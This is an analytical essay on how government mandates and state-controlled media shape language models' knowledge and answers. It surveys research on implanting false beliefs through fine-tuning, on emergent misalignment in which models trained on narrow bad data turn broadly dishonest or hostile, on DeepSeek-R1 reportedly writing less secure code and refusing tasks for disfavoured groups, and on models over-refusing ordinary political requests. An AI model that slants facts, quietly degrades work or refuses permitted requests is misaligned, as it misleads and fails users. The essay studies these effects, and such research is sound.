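Counting the sources on each side is a poor way to decide whether a question is contested, because a government can increase the number that repeat its position. Fifty newspapers in Velmar that repeat the ministry's figure of 240 add no evidence beyond the ministry's own. Anthropic's criterion, which is whether the evidence is ambiguous or the values differ, is harder to manipulate, though whoever applies it can still be wrong.

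The choice can at least be published, and then its effect can be calculated. Suppose a model passes 1,283 of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, or 95%. A critic says that the list omits ten important topics and writes nine pairs for each. If the model fails all 90, its score drops to

1,283 ÷ 1,440 = 89%.

The critic and the company can agree on how much including those ten topics in the test matters, even if they never agree on whether the topics belong there. This is a good answer to the claim that neutrality can't be compared or improved, but a weaker one to complaints about power, because the company can read the critic's results and leave the model unchanged.

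## Whether a mandate changes what a model knows

Tests of a chatbot's answers, such as the companies' scores for even-handedness, can't show whether a model that gives a wrong answer also lacks the right one. If a chatbot in Velmar gives the dam's death toll as the official 240, it may never have learned the correct figure of 3,000. It may have learned that figure and then lost it when its developer trained it on the official toll. Or it may still have the correct figure but give the official one when asked.

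If a mandate to give a false death toll for a dam failure only stops the model from stating what it knows, the model might soon answer accurately if a new government lifted the mandate. If the mandate has replaced that knowledge, the false toll may affect work that nobody considers political, such as an engineer's estimate of how many people a similar dam endangers.

"Knowing" is a loose word for what a language model does. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, so the same model might rely on a figure of 3,000 in one task and 240 in another. Researchers therefore have to look for a fact in several settings before concluding that it is missing.

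### Recognising a subject and choosing a response

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) distinguishes between a model's detection of a sensitive subject and the subsequent routing, a learned policy that determines whether the model answers accurately, slants the answer or refuses. On this account, political fine-tuning mostly leaves the model's knowledge of the facts in place and changes the routing.

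To study the first step, Frank used 24 questions on six subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and 24 similar questions on subjects unconnected with the Chinese Communist Party. As a model reads a question, each stage of its processing produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A probe is a simple classifier that gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

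score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆.

Here the h's are the model's numbers and the w's are the weights. A high score means the probe classifies the question as sensitive.

Every probe sorted all 48 questions correctly, but this means very little because a probe with 4,096 weights can split 48 questions into almost any two groups. Frank's probes did just as well at telling food from technology, and at sorting questions that Frank had labelled at random.

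A harder test was to train the probe on five of the subjects and test it on the sixth. Across eight models, the probes got 94% to 100% right, compared with about half for random labels. The models therefore represent something that the sensitive subjects have in common. But this may be little more than a connection to China, which the control questions didn't rule out. A probe on Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, scored 99%, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to teach it the Party's list of sensitive subjects. Detecting the subject also doesn't show that the model has learned what happened in Tiananmen Square.

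### The same questions in English and Chinese

A model's answers in another language are better evidence of what it knows. Frank put 32 sensitive questions to the models in English and 16 in Chinese, and had Google's Gemini score the Chinese answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda):

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Slant of the other Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 (Zhipu) | 0% | 18.8% | 3.75 |
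| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 0% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 0% | 12.5% | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 12.5% | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 18.8% | 1.83 |

GLM-Z1 is the clearest case. In English it gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all 32 questions, even the provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Its developer can't have removed the facts from the model, because it still gives them in English.

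The slanted Chinese answers are harder to interpret. The model may have learned different accounts of 1989 from Chinese and English text, and may give whichever matches the language of the question. That explains refusals less well, since newspapers and books rarely contain a refusal to discuss their own subject.

Not every language gap comes from a mandate. Microsoft's model also refused more often in Chinese, and human readers classed 59% of its Chinese answers as evasive. The comparison is also uneven, because the Chinese set contained only the accusatory and provocative questions, while the English set also had milder ones. Four refusals among the harsher questions in each language would be enough to produce Qwen3-8B's refusal rates of 12.5% in English and 25% in Chinese, even if language had no effect. The uneven question sets don't explain GLM-Z1's result, since it refused nothing in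 English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages.

Companies under the same law produced very different models. Human readers classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese-language answers as propaganda. They classed none of GLM-4-9B's as propaganda and judged 88% to be accurate. Chinese law regulates services offered to the public, so a company could release a model that gives fairly frank answers and censor its own app with a filter. The DeepSeek model in the table is a small Alibaba Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the full R1's answers, so some of its slant may come from Alibaba.

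The Qwen results also suggest that slant can replace refusal. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of the Chinese questions, while the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 refused none and received the highest possible score for slant. The Gemini scores need some caution, however, because in a related task Gemini classed 43 answers as politically evasive and a human reader agreed about only 14.

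Sixteen questions is also a very small sample. In a separate screen of 46 models, Frank first used eight questions and found that Kimi K2 censored Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more than comparable Western ones. With 32 questions, the gap shrank to 9 points.

### What censored models still know

Models can also reveal suppressed facts without a change of language. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from an American model and verified with another.

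The Qwen models often gave false or evasive answers, but sometimes they answered the same question correctly. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts. After the team altered it in ways that taught it nothing about these subjects, it gave 73%, so the additional facts must have been in the model already.

The models could also identify many of their own falsehoods. When the team showed a Qwen model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy nearly as reliably as an uncensored American model did. Asking directly whether it had just made a mistake was less useful. The smaller model said it had made a mistake more often after accurate answers than after false ones.

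Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so 73% is not an estimate of how much censored models know in general. A model would never correctly answer a question about a subject missing from its pretraining text, so that question would be less likely to be included in the test. The 27% of facts that never appeared in the model's answers may include some that it did not learn.

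García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, found that political refusals can be removed from open-weight models without removing refusals of harmful requests. But the answers that replace the refusals may not be accurate. When Frank disabled the censorship in three small models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9% to 53.1%). One of the three models, Microsoft's, had little censorship to disable.

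The same intervention stopped Qwen3-8B from refusing, but the model confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and the Hundred Flowers campaign, a short period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism, with the Battle of Waterloo. About 1% of its answers were accurate. Frank infers that the intervention damaged the model's factual knowledge along with its censorship. That fits the other study, in which closely related Qwen models contained a good deal of knowledge about these subjects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence", which also suits Qwen3-8B.

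### Implanting a false fact

All of these models had learned facts but withheld them. A state that wanted to remove those facts would have to replace them, and researchers have tested how well that works, though for safety research rather than censorship. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented documents, refining a method that Anthropic researchers had tried earlier in 2025. They tested 24 false claims in three ways.

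One set of tests checked whether the model used the claim in related work. For example, a model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F might have to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. In another set, the researchers challenged the claim by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asking it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, or having a second model argue against it. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model's internal numbers for the claim looked like those for true statements.

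| Kind of false claim | Example | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Lasted under pressure; the strictest probes could not tell it from real knowledge |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly lasted; the strictest probes missed three claims out of five |
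| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly lasted, but the strictest probes detected it |
| Contradiction of basic science | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under pressure; the strictest probes detected it |

The gravity claim failed because it contradicts so much else. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, but under the false inverse cube law the force would fall to an eighth, and planets could not keep stable orbits. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as a mistake when asked to criticise a text.

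Giving a model longer to think did little to weaken the claims it had absorbed. One model that had absorbed the false baking temperature mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

A false death toll can also conflict with other records. If Velmar's census showed 3,000 fewer people in the valley after the flood, a model that had learned the official toll of 240 would need another explanation for the remaining 2,760. Slocum and colleagues addressed this problem by writing a detailed background for every claim. Velmar's government could likewise order documents about a wave of emigration. If the official figure contradicted more records, the developer would have to invent more of the country's history.

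None of the 24 claims came from a government, so the experiment is only an analogy for a mandate. Slocum and colleagues also caution that they implanted isolated facts, whereas an official ideology connects many facts and value judgements. Values may be trainable in a similar way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a written policy for the models' behaviour. Two models given identical further training could then end up with different values, depending on which policy their documents had discussed.

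*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested whether small models could tell 24 real names from invented ones, such as the name of a non-existent river. Models that had each been trained on a single false fact became worse at this, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. A model that had only read a false fact in its prompt still represented it internally as false. In Velmar, a system prompt would therefore be more likely to hide the model's knowledge of the real toll than to replace it.

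### Code written for disfavoured customers

If training on politics affects more than politics, the effects might appear in ordinary technical work. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike looked for such effects in code written by DeepSeek-R1, whose developer is subject to China's core-values rule. CrowdStrike ran the full model itself, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the results.

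CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, in areas such as databases and cryptography, and varied a line in the prompt about the customer, which might be a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. R1 attempted every task five times with each of the 121 versions of this line, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model then judged how secure the code was, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also marked.

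With no details about the customer, 19% of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. Lawfare gives the figure for a Western open model as 16%. When R1 was writing for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%:

(27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 ≈ 0.43.

Some of that increase may have nothing to do with Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a Washington Post report, reports a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems when the prompt named no group. If the two figures are comparable, the rate was 4.4 points higher when the prompt mentioned Tibet. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so that would mean 68 vulnerable programs instead of 57, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

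Testing 120 altered versions also creates a risk of false positives. If none of the wording had any effect, about six versions would still differ from the baseline at the usual 5% threshold. CrowdStrike found significant differences for several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs, but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The company also sells cybersecurity services, so it stands to gain if companies worry about code written by AI.

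R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. R1 sometimes noted in its reasoning that the group was sensitive and wrote a detailed plan with pieces of code, but then answered with a one-sentence refusal, so it could evidently do the work. No filter was running, which means the refusal came from the model itself.

### Why the code might have got worse

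CrowdStrike says it can't establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests instead that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association then affected the code it wrote.

In the results that Tom's Hardware mentions, the model wrote its worst code for Islamic State. Flaws appeared in 42.1% of those programs, and the model refused 61% of the requests. Developers in any country would train a model not to help Islamic State, so ordinary safety training could have lowered the quality of code for groups the model had learned to treat as dangerous. Chinese political training may have added Falun Gong to those groups.

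The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions a more ordinary possible explanation, that there are fewer good programming sources connected with places like Tibet. The wording of a prompt can also affect code without any political content. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), a coercive opening to a prompt made code less correct and increased security warnings. By contrast, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave two Western models demographic descriptions of the user and found no pattern in the security flaws, but none of the descriptions was of a banned group.

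Results from one of DeepSeek's smaller models count against CrowdStrike's suggestion that political training caused the insecure code. DeepSeek trained this model, a version of Meta's Llama, on R1's answers. CrowdStrike reports that it often showed even stronger biases in its code than R1 did, but Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their study because it produced far fewer political falsehoods than R1. If political training were the cause, one would expect the less censored model to have less of the problem. However, it could have picked up R1's associations without many of its false answers.

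An outside attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed. The LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches, none of which found a noticeable difference between two of the political phrases and a neutral one. In the programming problems modelled on real software projects, R1 began to refuse only when the prompt linked the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

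These results don't refute CrowdStrike's finding. The first approach used 100 answers per phrase, too few to detect an eight-point difference reliably. It also rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for the rate to rise. A test with 282 samples and conventional security software avoided some of these problems and still found no effect. The team notes that CrowdStrike left out details of its design, and that they themselves had no background in security. For now, the claim that a political mandate makes code less secure rests on one company's unreplicated experiment.

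### When narrow errors spread

CrowdStrike's suggestion draws on experiments in which training a model on one kind of bad answer changed its behaviour on other tasks. The best known is by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the model then gave harmful or hostile answers in about 20% of unrelated tasks, up from none. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans.

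Later experiments found the same with other kinds of error. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all four became broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers on other subjects as well. After the financial training, one of them recommended "absolute censorship" to limit cultural and political diversity. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), bad examples in mathematics, code or medicine made models dishonest in unrelated areas, even when only 1% to 5% of the training data was bad.

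*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also tested a method closer to how developers use human ratings. It trained models on the answers that biased simulated users liked best, and the models became less honest, although nobody had written a false example. Raters in Velmar who prefer "240" might have a similar effect.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns what sort of character to play. If it is trained on thousands of examples of an assistant giving bad advice without warning, it may become careless or malicious about everything. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* extends the argument to models that learn to deny having preferences. It predicts that their dishonesty will spread, but this is an inference, not an experimental result.

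If the explanation is right, training a model to contradict a fact it has learned could harm its honesty more than teaching it the false version from the start. Training on "240" teaches a model to state a falsehood if it retains the figure of 3,000, but only teaches it a number if it never learned that figure. A developer who leaves the burial registers in the pretraining text and changes the answer later would therefore run the greater risk of teaching the model to deceive, although its users would have a better chance of recovering the real toll.

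The effects of political mandates may not spread so widely. The experiments used advice that could hurt the person asking, such as dangerous medical advice, whereas a model may treat an official account of history as an ordinary disagreement between sources. A mandate also applies to recognisable subjects, so the model can learn them as exceptions. In Frank's tests, the Qwen models that gave the most slanted answers about Tiananmen remained neutral about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, where the National Guard killed four students. Their slant did not extend even to another country's violence against protesters, let alone to medicine or code.

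### The experiment that is still needed

Frank, CrowdStrike, and Casademunt and colleagues studied models whose developers work under a real mandate, but they had no copies of those models without the political training to compare them with. The experiments on implanted facts and narrow errors could make that comparison, but they used models specially trained for research, and their results may not transfer to models trained under a mandate. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces inside a model, which researchers can use to identify the subject. A company that mixes a few thousand political examples into a much larger training set may leave weaker traces and cause smaller side effects.

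*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a closer test, a 2026 experiment that trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The training had less effect on questions further from the politics in those conversations, but it still changed the results of a separate task that measured gender bias. This is evidence that political training can affect other tasks. But the conversations expressed opinions that ordinary people hold, not falsehoods that a state requires, and the task did not measure honesty or code security.

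A direct test would be to train three copies of one model, the first on the answers a regulator wants, the second on accurate answers to the same questions, and the third on an equal number of wrong answers about something harmless, such as baking. If only the first copy then wrote worse code or became less honest about medicine, the political content would be the likely cause. If the third did too, the cause would be training on false answers in general.

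## How one state's rules reach users in other countries

China's chatbot rules cover services for the mainland public, so no Chinese official tests ChatGPT or Claude before release. But the Chinese state also tells newspapers what to print, and American companies train their models on web pages that repeat those articles. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) argues that such text already makes American models' answers more favourable to governments that control their press.

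An order to newspapers can have the same effect as a mandate on chatbots. If Velmar's government made every newspaper give the dam's death toll as 240, a foreign developer that collected text from their websites would train its model on the official figure, perhaps without knowing about the order.

### Scripted news in the training text

Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training dataset with about 190 million Chinese documents from the web, for text from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first held 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

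They compared documents by their sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure works out as

similarity = (sequences in both documents) ÷ √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second).

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two articles with 500 sequences each would therefore need to share 100, which would hardly happen by accident.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, while the share for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

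The paper reports about 41 times as many matches for state text as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison counts copies of state text anywhere on the web, but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was 12 times as common, which is the fairer figure.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of the text in their finished models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words of each. Five models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. The models did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, although the state phrases were harder to predict, so they had probably seen the text in training. Messing, a co-author of the paper, later found much higher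 rates in newer models.

Both studies are descriptive. They help to locate the text but don't measure its effect on answers.

### Training a model on the scripts

Only one of the six studies changed a model's training text, so it is the only one that shows the text's causal effect. Waight and colleagues took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose training data included very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on scripted news. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, or on general Chinese web text. They then gave every copy the same English training in following instructions.

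GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of the original model. A copy retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also raised the rate, but by less. Once the copies had been trained on 64,000 documents, the team asked them in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The copy trained on scripts said China was a democratic country, while the one trained on web text called it an autocratic state.

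Scripts had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics. Exposure to more text about Chinese politics can't explain that difference, so the comparison is good evidence.

Some of the effect carried over to other languages, mainly traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the mainland's simplified Chinese. An American model could therefore pass on some of the mainland's official line to people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, who write in traditional characters, even if they never read a mainland newspaper.

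The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in commercial training. Llama was trained on the scripts at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better, whereas a commercial model is trained on them among trillions of other words. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and don't claim to know how closely it matches the companies' methods.

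### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from this text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers to hide their original language. Nine research assistants picked the more favourable answer in each pair. They picked the one originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

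The team then used language models as judges to test more systems. The judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A further study found the same pattern with real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

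These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, because the team held the question and the model constant. They don't show that state media caused the difference, since people may write more warmly about their own country without any official telling them to, and a model would learn that warmth from Chinese text too.

Chinese writers' patriotism alone would not explain why several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for the United States or Britain. State media's treatment of friendly governments might explain the pattern.

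### Beyond China

The last study compared 37 other countries. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that one government's control of the press would affect much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's politics, in both English and the local language. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical.

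This result is a correlation. Messing repeated the comparison with current models and 38 countries, and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5. A correlation that strong is unlikely to be due to chance, but countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Some have little text online, so government websites might dominate a model's training text even without censorship. The pattern persisted when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English, so a peculiarity of English text doesn't explain it.

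No single study proves that state media shaped ChatGPT or Claude, as the team acknowledges. Their case rests on four findings combined. State media text is on the web, the models can recite parts of it, similar text changed Llama's answers, and the commercial models differ between languages as one would expect if state media had influenced them. I find no other explanation that fits all four findings as well, but the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

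According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots. Some governments may now be trying to. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based web domains that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some observers suspect that the network's purpose is to get pro-Kremlin text into training data.

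State outlets have an advantage because they can afford to give their articles away. Many independent newspapers charge readers, and some, such as the New York Times, have sued to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. If those newspapers succeed, state media could make up a larger share of the news that models learn from.

### Ten models and ten governments

American models also withhold some criticism of foreign governments when users write in English. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from six companies. The Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms.

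The study covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, the requests concerned a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the ruling party, and the government as a whole.

For each of these targets, the Board asked for a critical protest flyer, a satirical limerick, a justification of violence, and a violent limerick. It also asked three yes-or-no questions: whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. In March 2026 it sent every request five times from an internet address in Australia and collected 13,524 answers.

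The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and ordinary limericks about the restrictive places, and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high where the law punished criticism. The margin of error is wide, from 2.8 to 27 times, partly because the sample included only ten places. The law made no significant difference to refusals of the opinion questions (41% for both groups) or the violent requests (over 90% for both).

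The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Both Gemini models come from Google, so the company's training text or general policy can't easily explain why only one refused. Later training is a more likely reason.

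Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. It wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

### Do the refusals follow the law?

Some models cited local law when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China, and DeepSeek-V3.2 mentioned Saudi laws on public discourse and assembly. In other refusals, models cited rules that they ignored elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it did not make protest material about any political leader, but it did make protest flyers about Trump. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

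Refusals by country match the law only roughly. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) gives a refusal rate of 45% for China. CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes* lists China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as having the most refusals. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey.

In the Board's figures, the ten models refused on average about 23.5% of requests concerning Taiwan and 11% of those concerning the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't explain this, because people there are free to criticise their president. Turkey has a law against insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both produced all five flyers against Erdoğan. The models may be responding to how sensitive a subject appears in their training text, and the law is only one sign of that sensitivity.

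The Board says it cannot determine the cause, but suggests training text, safety training, company policy or a combination. Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

The Board also concludes that protesters in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China than with one about another country. Its test doesn't quite establish that, because the request for a flyer began by stating there was a protest in the country concerned and didn't mention Australia. A model could reasonably infer that the user was in Bangkok and might be arrested for handing out the flyer.

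Other answers suggest this danger matters. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Asking for a flyer for a protest outside the Chinese consulate in Brisbane would be a better test, because a refusal would deny help with a lawful protest in a free country.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, though the Board states that Meta had no role in the research, and Llama's poor result gives no sign of favouritism. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the Board wants to advise other AI companies, none of which has publicly shown interest. The Board therefore has something to gain from finding problems in their models. Others can check its work using the published prompts and figures.

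Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to questions.

### A Claude model that criticised China more readily

*InfoOps Bench*, also published in July 2026, contains a result that seems to contradict the Board's. Quelle and colleagues mainly tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. To learn whether models that declined were avoiding harm or just avoiding politics, they added two sets of 50 claims each, one of harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and one of documented criticisms of China, such as its mass detention of Uyghurs.

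They put each claim to the models in four ways. A model complied if its post kept the claim at full strength:

| Model | Complied, harmless claims | Complied, China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 86% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
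| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |

Claude Opus 5 helped more with criticism of China than with harmless facts, whereas the Claude models in the Board's test were reluctant to criticise Xi. Newer training could explain some of the difference. The Board tested Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, neither of which Quelle and colleagues included, and Anthropic's models can change a good deal between versions. For example, Opus 4.8 complied about 3% of the time on the claims from state outlets, compared with 13.2% for Opus 5.

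The task probably matters at least as much, because Llama 4 Maverick responded differently in the two tests. It refused all five requests for flyers against Xi, but its compliance in *InfoOps Bench* was only about five points lower for criticism of China than for harmless facts. A post stating that Taiwan governs itself need not attack a named leader or help anyone organise a protest. The user also supplies the claim for a post, whereas the model has to choose the accusations for a flyer itself.

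Opus 5's higher score for criticism of China may not mean much either. Quelle and colleagues attribute its low score on harmless claims to general caution about political posts. With only 50 claims in each set, a 13-point gap could also result from the choice of claims, especially if a model treats all four versions of a claim alike. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 leaned the other way, so the result doesn't describe Claude models in general.

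### Chinese models inside foreign products

Chinese rules can also reach foreign users when companies abroad build open-weight Chinese models into their products, as Humain and some Russian developers have done. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Google's cloud service offers DeepSeek models to other businesses. Free Chinese models can spread without a sale, whereas Russia's Sberbank has to find foreign buyers for its adaptable models. Customers who use a product built on a free Chinese model may never learn where the model came from.

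At least some of these models keep their political behaviour when they run outside the developer's own app. The Oversight Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud with the optional content filters switched off, so a filter in DeepSeek's app can't have affected the results. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to the opinion questions about China favoured the authorities, as did 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers. R1 favoured the Turkish authorities in only 2% of its answers about them, so it did not simply defer to every government.

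Users do not have to write in Chinese to get answers favourable to China. Messing compared nine current models and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Some of its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

The results for Kimi K3 make it possible to estimate how much of this behaviour comes from an output filter and how much from training. Kimi complied with 24% of the 200 China-critical prompts, or 48. Its developer, Moonshot, blocked another 55 with a filter in its own service. Even if a copy without the filter had complied with all 55, its rate would have been

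(48 + 55) ÷ 200 = 51.5%.

That is still more than 36 points below its 88% for harmless claims, so over half of the 64-point gap came from the model and would remain if another company ran it.

Chinese models don't all behave the same way. GLM 5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), complied with 92% of the China-critical claims, more than any Claude or GPT-5.6 model in the test. Frank had found an earlier GLM model mostly accurate even in Chinese. A buyer therefore has to test the particular model rather than rely on its country of origin.

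Developers can also retrain a model specifically to change its political answers. Hong Kong's developers reduced the refusals they found in DeepSeek, and in February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. The political effect of fine-tuning a model only for a company's own business is less clear, because these audits tested the models directly rather than finished foreign products. A hotel chain that trained a Chinese model on booking questions would have little reason to check its political answers, and might discover a problem only when a guest asked whether a Chinese visa was valid in Taipei.
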